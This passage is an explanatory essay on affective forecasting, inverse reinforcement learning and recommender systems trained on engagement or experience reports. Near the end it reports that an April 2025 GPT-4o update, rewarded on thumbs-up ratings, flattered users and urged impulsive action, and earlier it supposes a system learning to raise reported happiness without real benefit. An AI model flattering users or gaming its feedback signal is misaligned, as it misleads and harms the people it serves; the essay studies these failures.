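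Levine and colleagues then tried to clear up the misunderstanding. Before an exam, some students predicted how happy they would be in general if they got a disappointing grade. Others first answered two extra questions, about how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students whose grades did turn out lower than expected, the results were:

| | Predicted happiness | Later happiness |
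|---|---|---|
| Usual question, feelings in general | 4.42 | 6.36 |
| Clarified question, feelings in general | 5.40 | 6.03 |
| Feelings about the grade | 4.34 | 4.04 |

Clarifying the question cut the error by two-thirds, from 1.94 points to 0.63. The students were good at predicting how a bad grade would feel and much worse at predicting the grade. Sixty per cent expected an A of some kind, and 18 per cent got one. For a student deciding how hard to study, mispredicting the grade is likely to be the more serious mistake. So when people choose badly, a researcher should also check whether they were wrong about what would happen or about how it would feel.

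Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies covering 9,870 participants. The table gives the average gap, in standard deviations, between predicted and actual feelings. A gap of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Question about actual feelings | Asked immediately | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

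In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert argue that the analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified and miscoded others, and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. After their corrections, the gap for feelings about an event rose from 0.37 to 0.53 when measured after a delay, and from −0.01 to 0.50 when measured immediately after the event. They also suggest other explanations for the new experiments' results. For instance, the extra questions about the exam might have worked by making students think less about their grade.

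In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied that even with their critics' changes, the gap was still largest for general questions after a delay. Students who had answered the extra questions also expected to think about their grade as much as the other students did.

One disagreement was over what counts as a delay. In an earlier experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, people had read about a child's death, answered questions such as how well written the story was, and only then rated their feelings. Levine and colleagues ran a similar experiment. People who had seen only a summary predicted, on average, that they would rate their bad feelings at 4.92 out of 9. Those who read the whole article averaged 4.33 immediately afterwards, 3.41 after the questions about the writing, and 2.93 after a two-minute neutral video. The forecast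 did not differ significantly from the immediate rating, but it did differ significantly from the two later ones. Even a short distraction can therefore make an accurate forecast look wrong.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their feelings in general, but they dispute whether people also overestimate how strongly they will feel while thinking about the event. Some overestimation remained even with the clarified exam question. Lench later took part in research on the 2020 American election, and PsyPost reported the main finding under the headline *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results*.

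People can forecast the intensity of a feeling correctly and still badly misjudge total utility. Suppose an election defeat lowers a voter's happiness by 5 points whenever she thinks about it and has no effect at other times. She expects to think about it for 40 per cent of her waking hours but does so for only 5 per cent. Her forecast is an average loss of 5 × 0.40 = 2 points, and the real loss is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 points. She overestimated the effect eightfold because she misjudged how often she would think about the defeat.

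Levine and colleagues reply that people may reasonably care more about intensity than about average mood. Years after losing a child, parents may feel extreme distress only when they think of the death, and their general mood may be about the same as before. They still have good reason to keep their other children from playing in traffic. The example is a good reason not to treat every precaution against a rare, intense sorrow as a forecasting error. It also suggests that the parents want their children to live, whatever the effect on anyone's average mood.

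Forecasts of ordinary days seem more accurate. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (2026), Moeck and colleagues had 209 people predict their feelings for the next day and then rate their feelings nine times a day for a week. In a second study, 69 people named an unpleasant event each day for two weeks and predicted how it would feel. People could tell which days and events would be better or worse than usual, though they sometimes slightly misjudged how good or bad they would feel. This is encouraging for everyday choices, because someone deciding between two evenings mainly needs to know which will be better.

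### Commuting, smoking and Facebook

Outside the laboratory, researchers can usually see what people chose and ask how they feel now, but have no record of what those people expected. Commuting is a typical case. Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Economic Consequences of Mispredicting Utility*, argue that people overestimate how much they will gain from income and status and underestimate how much they will gain from family, friends and hobbies. Someone with this bias would accept too long a commute for a better-paid job. Frey and Stutzer find that data on commuting and reported well-being are consistent with their theory.

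The same data could also fit other explanations. A father may commute for ninety minutes so that his daughter can stay at her school, and report low well-being because the journey is as tiresome as he expected. The medical students' rankings also give some reason to doubt that wrong forecasts explain the pursuit of status, since the students didn't expect prestige to make them happier. To test whether commuters forecast wrongly, researchers would have to question them before they took the job.

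Cigarette taxes offer another way to test whether people's choices make them as happy as they could be. A higher price normally makes buyers worse off, since it leaves them with less money or fewer cigarettes. If people who are likely to smoke instead become happier when the tax goes up, smoking at the old price probably wasn't making them as happy as they could be. Researchers would need to follow everyone likely to smoke, because a survey of current smokers would miss those who quit. Even then, the rise in happiness wouldn't explain why people had smoked at the old price. One smoker may have wrongly expected to be miserable without cigarettes, while another may have known for years that she would be happier but failed to stop. Asking both of them, before the tax rises, how they would feel after quitting would help distinguish the two cases.

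Trials that pay people to deactivate their Facebook accounts can come closer to the full comparison, because researchers can randomly choose who stops. Beforehand, the researchers can ask everyone what payment they would accept for a month away and how they expect to feel. They can then sample people's moods during the month and afterward ask what they would accept for a second month. Suppose a woman asks for $100 and expects to feel worse, but feels better. If she asks for only $40 for the second month, her first price was probably based at least partly on a wrong forecast. If she still asks for $100, she may value hearing from her cousins even though it doesn't improve her mood, or she may find the site hard to resist.

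If people felt better after quitting Facebook, that wouldn't by itself show that using it was a mistake, since they may want news of a sick friend or a local election even if the news makes them gloomy.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting a reward, which is the motivation to pursue it, from liking it, which is the pleasure of getting it. The two usually go together, but they can vary independently. For example, how much someone wants to eat a particular food depends on how much she likes the taste and, separately, on how hungry she is.

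In the terms used here, wanting is one source of decision utility, and liking belongs to experienced utility. A man who checks his phone forty times in an evening may feel a strong pull each time and almost no pleasure when he looks. Checking the phone would then have a high decision utility, and an observer who judged his enjoyment from his choices alone would greatly overestimate it.

People can also mispredict what they will want. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who chose afterwards, when they had become curious. The first group apparently underestimated how much they would want the answers. The experiment doesn't show which group was mistaken about pleasure, since the answers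 may have been disappointing and the chocolate delicious.

Wanting without liking is the strongest candidate for a choice error because the usual defences of a choice don't apply. The man with the phone can't say that the evening was pleasant, and if he expected no pleasure, he can't blame his forecast either. He could still defend his choice by naming another aim, such as being available for a sick parent. But if he has no such aim, and says both before and afterwards that he would rather not look, then only the pull he felt supports the choice, not anything he cares about.

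A person's own view of an urge matters. A runner in the last miles of a marathon wants to go on, even though she may dislike every step. She has trained for months and will be glad the next day that she finished, so her wanting fits an aim she holds when she is rested and away from the course. Bernheim and Rangel's addict wants the drug when he meets a cue, but he may have no such aim at other times. If he likes the drug less than he expects to, he is also making a forecasting error.

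### Correcting the forecast and offering the choice again

Comparing choices, forecasts and feelings can narrow down the explanations for a disputed choice. To decide between those that remain, researchers need to change one thing and see whether the choice changes. Suppose they recruit people who spend most evenings on their phones and record how they feel on those evenings and on randomly chosen evenings without a phone. They then show a random half of the participants an accurate record of their own moods and ask everyone to plan the following week.

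If the people who saw their records plan fewer evenings on the phone than those who didn't, and keep to the plan, wrong forecasts were part of the problem. Being watched can't explain the difference, because the researchers watched both groups. The records have to be the participants' own, since a person shown an average can reply that she is different. Collecting such records is feasible for snacks, songs and walks. It is much harder for marriage or tenure, where nobody lives through both options and researchers have to rely on people in similar circumstances.

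Some people will understand their records and carry on as before. The researchers can then offer them a lock that blocks the phone after eight o'clock and can't be undone until morning. A person who accepts the lock has made an accurate forecast but doesn't trust herself to act on it. If she refuses it and can say what she gets from her phone besides pleasure, she probably has a different goal.

A refusal can also come from overconfidence. A man may turn down the lock because he is sure he will put the phone away without it. The researchers should therefore ask him to predict how many evenings he will spend on the phone, and check a month later. If he predicts five and spends twenty-five, he overestimated his self-control, even though he was right about his feelings, and they should offer him the lock again.

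## What experience reports would add to a preference learner

A researcher can ask the man with the phone what he expects, offer him a lock and check on him a month later, but a video app learning what he likes usually has only a log of what he watched. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of research on making AI systems serve human values, notes that most of this research assumes a system can work out what people value from their behaviour. To do that, the system also needs an assumption about how people's values affect what they do.

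### From choices to values

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is, and a system learns to act so that the total is high. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's actions and tries to infer the reward function behind them, usually assuming that people choose what is best for them apart from random mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system that assumes this person chooses what is best for them may predict their smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

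Evans and colleagues built a learner that allows for false beliefs and temptation. It works in four steps:

1. List possible explanations of a person's behaviour, each combining a reward function with a set of beliefs and a degree of impatience.
2. For each explanation, calculate how good every action would look to the person at the time. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.
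3. Turn these values into probabilities. The chance of an action is proportional to exp(α × value), where a higher α means fewer random slips.
4. Compare the probabilities with what the person did, and give more credence to the explanations that made it likely.

Suppose a man sets out for a vegetarian café four steps away and reaches a doughnut shop after two. A doughnut gives him 5 points at once and −2 a step later, for a total of 3. The café gives him 2 points at once and 6 a step later, for a total of 8. (This simplifies the street grid that Evans and colleagues used, with k and α both set to 1.) From his starting point, the doughnut looks worth 5/3 − 2/4, or about 1.2, and the café 2/5 + 6/6, or 1.4, so he heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut looks worth 5 − 2/2, or 4, and the café only 2/3 + 6/4, or about 2.2, so he goes in.

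The table compares this explanation with two others that involve no impatience. The last row swaps the totals, so the doughnut is worth 8 and the café 3.

| Explanation | Sets out for the café | Then enters the doughnut shop | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the café more, but is impatient | 56% | 86% | 48% |
| Values the café more, not impatient | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Values doughnuts more, not impatient | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

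If the learner starts by giving the three explanations equal probability, it ends up giving the first a probability of 97 per cent. It therefore infers that the man prefers the café, even though he ate a doughnut.

In one test, Evans and colleagues gave the learner three trips, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The learner put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, while a learner that did not account for impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent, plus or minus 7 points, thought the person preferred the café. The learner came close to the human average, but people were almost evenly split, so matching their average is weak evidence that the learner was right. Evans and colleagues say the field needs an alternative to human judgment as its standard.

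The learner's output also depends on how its designer defines the man's real preference. In this model, his real preference is the total without discounting, and the discounting is a bias. This is the time neutrality that Kahneman and colleagues defended. A designer who thought impatience was part of what the man wanted could use the same equations and conclude that his choice at the shop door satisfied his real preference.

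The true explanation may also be missing from the list. The man may have gone in because he saw a friend at the counter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that every realistic model of behaviour will contain such errors. According to *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare* (2025), economists likewise can determine how utility functions vary across a population only by making unrealistically strong assumptions.

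### Any values can fit any behaviour

More observations would help the learner choose between the explanations on its list, but they wouldn't show which explanations belong on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a strong version of this. They suppose the learner already has a person's policy, π, a complete description of what she would do in every possible situation. The learner has to split π into a reward function R, which contains what she values, and a planner p, which contains all her rationality and biases, so that p(R) = π.

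Every reward function R passes this test, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless. So a full record of Ana's behaviour is compatible with her loving hills, hating them or caring only about the price of tin.

The usual remedy in science is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and find that this doesn't help. Three absurd accounts of Ana are about as short as any account can be:

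- She values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and plans perfectly.
- She values avoiding exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these accounts needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Any account that reproduces her behaviour must contain that description in some form. A sensible account, in which she loves views and forgets drizzle, must also specify how forgetful she is and when. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the sensible account longer, though they don't prove it.

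They prove that every sensible account has an opposite of about the same length. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of a reward function before using it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so pairing −p with −R predicts the same behaviour as pairing p with R. Ana's choices therefore fit an account in which she loves views and is fairly good at getting them, but also one in which she hates views and is correspondingly bad at avoiding them.

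The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program, but only if they already knew the answer. Despite this result, people infer what others want all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and say that a learner needs some too, because it can't get them from observation alone.

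They suggest that looking at how a person reaches a decision might help. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have decided from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She acts the same way in both cases but reaches the decision by different steps. To use those steps, an observer has to know which part of her thinking represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, and that is much harder to establish in a brain than in a labelled program.

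### Adding reports of experience

Experience reports could help a learner tell good experiences from bad ones, but only if the designer assumes that people mostly answer truthfully and that higher numbers mean better feelings. Under those assumptions, if Ana enters −2 in the drizzle, the learner can presumably conclude that she wasn't enjoying it. The assumptions are needed because entering a number is also behaviour, and someone who always reported the opposite of what she felt could have entered the same one. They are modest assumptions, much easier to defend than a complete theory of Ana's biases.

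*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar assumption in a system for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Each time someone sees a video, the model infers three hidden quantities: how much the person consumes, how actively the person responds, and whether the response is positive or negative. The general mathematics would allow these quantities to get mixed up or reversed, so Chang and colleagues decide in advance which quantities can explain which kinds of feedback, and use satisfaction surveys and negative feedback to fix which direction counts as positive. In three separate training runs, liked and disliked videos were far apart on the third quantity, in the same direction each time.

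Truthful reports still leave much unexplained. Suppose that the weight an option carries in someone's choices is

D = w·e + g + b

where e is how the option feels when she lives through it, w is how much she cares about that, g is what the option does for her other goals, and b is error. Choices give the learner an estimate of D. With α = 1, for example, someone chooses an option with D = 3 over one with D = 0 about 95 per cent of the time. Reports give it an estimate of e. Neither source separates g from b.

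Suppose that a marathon and an evening of scrolling on a phone each have D = 3 and e = −2, and that w = 1. The remainder, D − w·e, is 3 + 2 = 5 for both.

| | Marathon | Scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| If the whole remainder is error (g = 0) | b = 5 | b = 5 |
| If the whole remainder is other goals (b = 0) | g = 5 | g = 5 |
| A plausible reading | g = 5, b = 0 | g = 1, b = 4 |
| Value without the error, on that reading | 3 | −1 |

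A learner that treats the whole remainder as error assumes that g is zero, and will discourage the runner from racing. If it instead assumes that b is zero, it will keep supplying videos to someone who would be better off without them. General knowledge about marathons and phones suggests that the runner's choice isn't a mistake and the scroller's is, but this could be wrong in a particular case. The runner may have entered on a drunken bet, and the person scrolling may be waiting for news of a sister in hospital.

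A remainder of zero doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, either. Suppose a gambler thoroughly enjoys an evening at the casino, so that D = 3 and e = 3. If he is losing the rent money, g might be −4, and b would then have to be 4. These two terms cancel out, so a learner with data only on choices and feelings would not detect a problem.

The example also takes w as given. Estimating w from how closely D follows e across many options works only if goals and errors are unrelated to feelings. A woman might go fell running, play chess and watch comedies. These score −2, 0 and 2 for how they feel to her, and 4, 2 and 0 for how well they serve her other goals. If w is 1 and she makes no errors, D is 2 for all three. The learner would then estimate w as 0, as if she didn't care how she feels. People often put up with unpleasant activities because they are worthwhile, so this problem is probably common.

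### Splitting the remainder

To determine how much of the remainder comes from goals and how much from errors, the learner needs the evidence a researcher would use: a forecast the person made beforehand, a second choice she made after seeing her own record, and her considered endorsement, meaning what she says she wants when she is rested, informed and away from the temptation.

Here is what the learner might find in the two cases:

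| | Marathon | Scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| First choice, D | 3 | 3 |
| Forecast of how it would feel | −2 | 1 |
| How it felt, e | −2 | −2 |
| D after seeing her own record | 3 | 0 |
| D on reflection | 3 | −1 |
| Other goals, g (D on reflection − e) | 5 | 1 |
| Error, b (first D − D on reflection) | 0 | 4 |

The runner knew how the race would feel, and she stands by her decision and enters another. The person scrolling expected the evening to feel like a 1, but it felt like a −2. Once she sees this, D falls by 3, the size of her forecasting error. It falls by one more point when she thinks about scrolling while away from her phone, which suggests that she feels a small pull toward scrolling that she doesn't endorse. She still gets something from it besides pleasure, perhaps news of friends, but not enough to make up for how it feels.

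The last two rows depend on treating the considered answer as free of error. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and people can reasonably question it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values shift even with the order of the questions. The runner may also be telling the learner what she would like to be true of herself. Her second choice is open to doubt too, because she may have changed her tastes or formed a habit in the meantime. Without the record, repeating a choice proves little, as the cold-water experiment showed. But the three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so a verdict that all of them support is fairly safe.

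A learner can have the correct value for g and still go wrong if it hasn't identified the goal. Suppose the woman runs marathons to raise money for a hospice. If the hospice closes, a system that has recorded marathons as something she values for their own sake will keep entering her for races. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple formal case in which a learner that confuses means with ends even slightly pursues a badly wrong objective.

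Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, separate value from temptation with fewer kinds of data and a stronger assumption. In their model, each film or video has an enrichment u, which is whatever the user genuinely wants from it, and a temptation v, which is its immediate appeal. Choices and ratings are different mixtures of the two:

choice score = c·u + (1 − c)·v

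rating score = r·u + (1 − r)·v

They assume that r is greater than c, because people usually think harder when rating something than when choosing it. Once a learner has values for c and r, it can solve the two equations for u and v. With c = 0.25 and r = 0.75, which are typical of their simulations, u is (3 × rating − choice)/2.

The marathon and the scrolling both have a choice score of 3. If the rating records only how each felt, both are rated −2, so u is (−6 − 3)/2 = −4.5 for both, and the model treats the race as pure temptation. If the learner instead asks the runner whether the race was worth it and she answers 4, u for the race rises to 4.5. The result therefore depends heavily on how the question is worded. A rating that lets people count everything they care about can keep the model from treating the marathon as temptation, but it is no longer a measure of experience.

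Anwar and colleagues tested their approach on simulated users and on a database of 32 million film ratings. The database doesn't record which films people were offered or which they picked, so they simulated those choices too. Their recommender beat the alternatives, but these tests can't show whether real ratings lean towards enrichment, as they assumed.

### Three uses of experience

A designer who has experience reports can use them as the learner's objective, as a signal to ask the user a question, or as one source of evidence among several.

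If experience reports are the **objective**, the learner recommends whatever will feel best. It recommends against the scrolling, but also against the marathon, since both have e = −2. This is sensible when people have almost no goals besides feeling good, such as when they choose between two equally effective ways to numb a tooth.

A strong enough system might also learn to make people report feeling better without improving anything else. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had people play a game in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Players' happiness depended on how surprising a win or loss was, given the odds, and not on the size of the reward. A system that maximized momentary happiness might therefore do better by arranging small, unexpected treats than by helping people get what they want most.

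The Chinese video company Kuaishou has moved partway towards this use. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) cite experienced utility theory as the basis for a one-question survey, "Are you satisfied with this video?" They train the company's ranking model on the answers as well as on viewing behaviour. The question can appear once someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so the answer is close in time to the experience. But satisfaction is an overall verdict that can differ from how the video felt to watch, since a viewer can be satisfied with a news report that upset her.

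Answers are also scarce. The company shows the question on about 0.5 per cent of views, and fewer than 2 per cent of those lead to a response, which is at most about one answer per 10,000 views. To support the survey, Li and colleagues show that viewers who report dissatisfaction also behave less favourably towards what they watched, which suggests that people answer seriously. But the answers are most valuable when they disagree with behaviour, because the viewing log is enough when the two agree.

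The learner could use experience reports **as a flag**, looking for options that people keep choosing but report as unpleasant, and prompting them about those choices. It would prompt both the runner and the person scrolling, and could stop prompting the runner after hearing the answer. This needs no estimate of w or g, and a mistaken flag takes only a moment of the user's time. However, an answer given at midnight with the phone in hand is subject to the same urge as the scrolling. Too many questions would also annoy people, who might start dismissing them unread. The flag would also miss the gambler, because he enjoys gambling every time.

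*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes a related rule for apps that suggest places to go. It defines the net benefit of an outing as the experienced benefit minus the cost of travel, and the app makes a suggestion only if the net benefit is likely enough to be positive. Suppose the app estimates the benefit of a restaurant at 5 points and the cost of travel at 4, and the difference has a standard deviation of 2. The chance of a positive net benefit is then about 69 per cent. An app that requires 80 per cent would make no suggestion or suggest somewhere nearer. A second version of the rule withholds a suggestion if the user would probably have a better time somewhere else. Uğurel and Yabe study these rules with simulated travellers because nobody can observe the evening a real user would otherwise have had.

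Both rules hold back the app's own advice and leave the user free to go anywhere, so a wrong estimate does little damage. But the app doesn't ask the user anything, so if she wants to visit a distant restaurant because her brother cooks there, the app won't learn that.

A preference learner can treat experience reports as one source of evidence, combining them with choices, forecasts and endorsements and allowing for errors in each. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent probability that a woman's scrolling is mainly a mistake. It offers her a phone lock, and its model predicts that 60 per cent of people who scroll by mistake would accept, compared with 10 per cent of people who have a good reason to scroll. If she accepts, the probability of a mistake rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86 per cent. If she refuses, it falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or 31 per cent.

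Of the three uses, only this one lets the learner recognize both the runner's goal and the gambler's error without waiting for a bad mood. It is also the hardest to get right, because the designer needs a source for the figures of 60 and 10 per cent, and bad figures can lead the learner to assign a high probability to the wrong answer. A cautious designer could have the learner ask the user whenever the probability is near 50 per cent.

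Chang and colleagues' system for YouTube combines sources in this way, and it raised the platform's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 per cent. It first predicts each response from the length of the video, the user's general habits and the circumstances of the session, then looks for the person's preference in what is left over. The system isn't designed to separate goals from errors. It treats the remainder as value, whereas a learner in Kahneman's spirit might treat it as error, and both treatments are assumptions. If someone reliably wants cookery videos late at night, for instance, the system may attribute some of that desire to the session, although the desire could be genuine.

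### When a model calls something a bias

The same naming problem arises in models that combine psychological theory with neural networks. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) started from BEAST, a psychological model of how people choose between gambles. BEAST combines an estimate of each gamble's average payoff with four tendencies, which Bourgin and colleagues call biases: expecting the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, attending to whether a result is a gain or a loss, and picking the option least likely to cause immediate regret. They trained a neural network to imitate BEAST's choices on tens of thousands of gambles, then adjusted it using real human choices. On data from a 2015 prediction competition, this cut the error by 24 per cent compared with the best earlier method.

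The improvement is good evidence that BEAST captures something about how people choose, but not that the four tendencies are mistakes. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a gamble that pays $6 three times out of four and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays $4.50 on average, 50 cents less than the certain option. But it gives the better result 75 per cent of the time, so a person who wants to avoid regret will choose it.

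Now suppose that she always learns what the other option would have paid, and that finding out she chose wrongly feels as bad as losing $2. If she takes the sure $5, she feels this regret three times out of four, which is equivalent to losing $1.50 on average. If she gambles, she feels it one time in four, which is equivalent to losing $0.50. The gamble is therefore better for her, because it spares her $1 worth of regret on average and she gives up only 50 cents in money. A record of her feelings would show that the supposed bias was serving her well. If she feels no such regret, the same choice may be an error, but a model fitted to her choices would be the same in either case.

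Better fit to people's choices can't settle the matter, and quite different models often fit about equally well. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an automated search for formulas that predict people's choices between gambles. The search found a version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, that predicted the more popular gamble 82.4 per cent of the time. A neural-network version of the theory had reached 82.33 per cent.

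*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trains a language model to predict choices between gambles, then labels the model's written reasoning with standard psychological effects. The labels include "Overestimation of Rare Events", which sounds like a mistake, and "Regret Theory" and "Salience of Losses", which might reflect what people care about. A preference learner that corrected for every effect on the list would be correcting some people's goals as well as their mistakes.

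### What the large datasets record

Both studies used choices13k, the dataset that Bourgin and colleagues introduced. It covers 13,006 pairs of gambles, and *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) reports more than a million decisions by 14,711 online workers. For most problems, the workers saw what they had won and what the other gamble would have paid, but nobody asked them how they felt. We can therefore use the data to learn about D but not e, even though workers who saw the forgone payoff may well have felt the regret that BEAST describes.

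Errors are easier to define in this dataset than in most of life, because the workers chose between amounts of money and earned a bonus of 10 per cent of one reward. *SimBench* (2025), which turns the problems into questions for language models, states the goal as "maximizing the amount of dollars received". Given that goal, choosing the option with the lower average payoff is a mistake. But a learner that took its definition of error from such problems would be badly prepared for choices about careers or friendships, where g is much larger and nobody has stated the goal.

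At least one large dataset combines choices with feelings. *Risk Taking for Potential Reward Decreases across the Lifespan* uses data from a smartphone game in which 25,189 people each made 30 choices between safe and risky options and rated their happiness 12 times. *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors* describes the laboratory version, in which participants were asked "How happy are you at this moment?" after every two or three choices. Each rating therefore reflects several recent results, and a learner would have to estimate how much each one contributed. The ratings also give no direct information about how the rejected options would have felt.

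A smaller experiment shows what reports can add when they cover the same outcomes as the choices. In *Models of Affective Decision Making* (Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues, 2016), 56 people rated how they expected to feel, or did feel, about winning and losing amounts between 20p and £12. They also chose between gambles and sure amounts in the same range. Models based on the reported feelings predicted their choices better than models based on the money alone.

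Most people avoid gambles in which they could lose about as much as they could win. Charpentier and colleagues found that losses and gains of the same size changed people's ratings of their feelings about equally, but people gave the feelings about losses more weight when they chose. The ratings therefore don't support the natural explanation that losing £6 feels worse than winning £6 feels good.

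Suppose that winning £9 feels like +3 and losing £4 feels like −2. An even chance of each then has an average of +0.5. Someone who gives losses double weight when choosing will value it at 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and turn it down, although accepting would feel better on average. A learner that had only her refusal could attribute it to the pain of losing, but her reports show that it comes from the extra weight. By Kahneman's test, that weight looks like an error. But she may want to be sure of going home with the £12 she was given at the start, and neither her choices nor her ratings would show that.

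## AI systems trained on choices or on later reports

Researchers asked the volunteers to rate their winnings and losses. A company that trains a recommender or a chatbot can also ask people how they feel, but it gets their clicks and viewing times without asking. The table lists some signals a company could train on and the kind of utility each most resembles.

| Signal | Closest kind of utility |
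|---|---|
| Clicks, replies and time spent | Decision utility in the moment |
| Asking whether someone wants more posts like this one | Decision utility on reflection |
| Thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer | Remembered utility of the last minute or so, mixed with predicted utility if the answer is advice |
| Rating once the results of the advice are known | Remembered utility of the whole episode |
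| Mood reported at random times of day | Instant utility |

### When longer sessions are worth less

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, so the host refills the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take them away. In their model, the platform also aims to help its users rather than earn advertising money, but it judges what they want by how long they stay.

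A user in the model sees one item after another:

- While she is interested, each item is worth v to her on average. It also costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead.
- After each item, she stays interested with probability q. Once she loses interest, further items are worth nothing to her.
- After each item, there is a probability p that impulse carries her straight on to the next one, whether or not she is still interested. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

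On average, she sees 1/(1 − q) items while she is interested and another p/(1 − p) out of impulse. So for each session,

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, she stays away altogether. In the table below, v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
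| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

Two of these versions produce sessions of 20 items, but one is worth 20 to the user and the other nothing. A platform that records only session lengths can't tell them apart. If the platform makes the content any more moreish than in the last row, she quits. Engagement therefore rises steadily and then drops to zero, which may be why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

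Moreish content can benefit the user if it is also slightly better. For example, if v rises from 2 to 2.2 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, the value of a session rises from 10 to 11. But if v keeps rising at the same rate, any increase in p above 0.5 lowers the value.

The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It also defines "value" as what the user thinks worthwhile on reflection, which Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat as her real preference. Someone who thoroughly enjoys the extra ten items loses no experienced utility, even if she later regrets them.

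### What Twitter's ranking selected

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter's ranking, which chose tweets by predicting whether a user would do things such as reply, retweet or linger. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

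The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
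| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the most recent tweets. Yet people were less keen to see the political tweets it selected. This is good evidence that engagement can conflict with what people say they want, but weaker evidence that the ranking made reading Twitter less pleasant. That's because readers felt more of all four emotions, including happiness, and the survey didn't combine them into an overall rating.

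Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty they had rated. This feed made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's ranking did, but it left out many tweets from their political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

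A feed that people enjoy more may therefore show them less disagreement. The pool of tweets was so small that it may not have included many civil ones from the other side. But when Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgments of the chatbots' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

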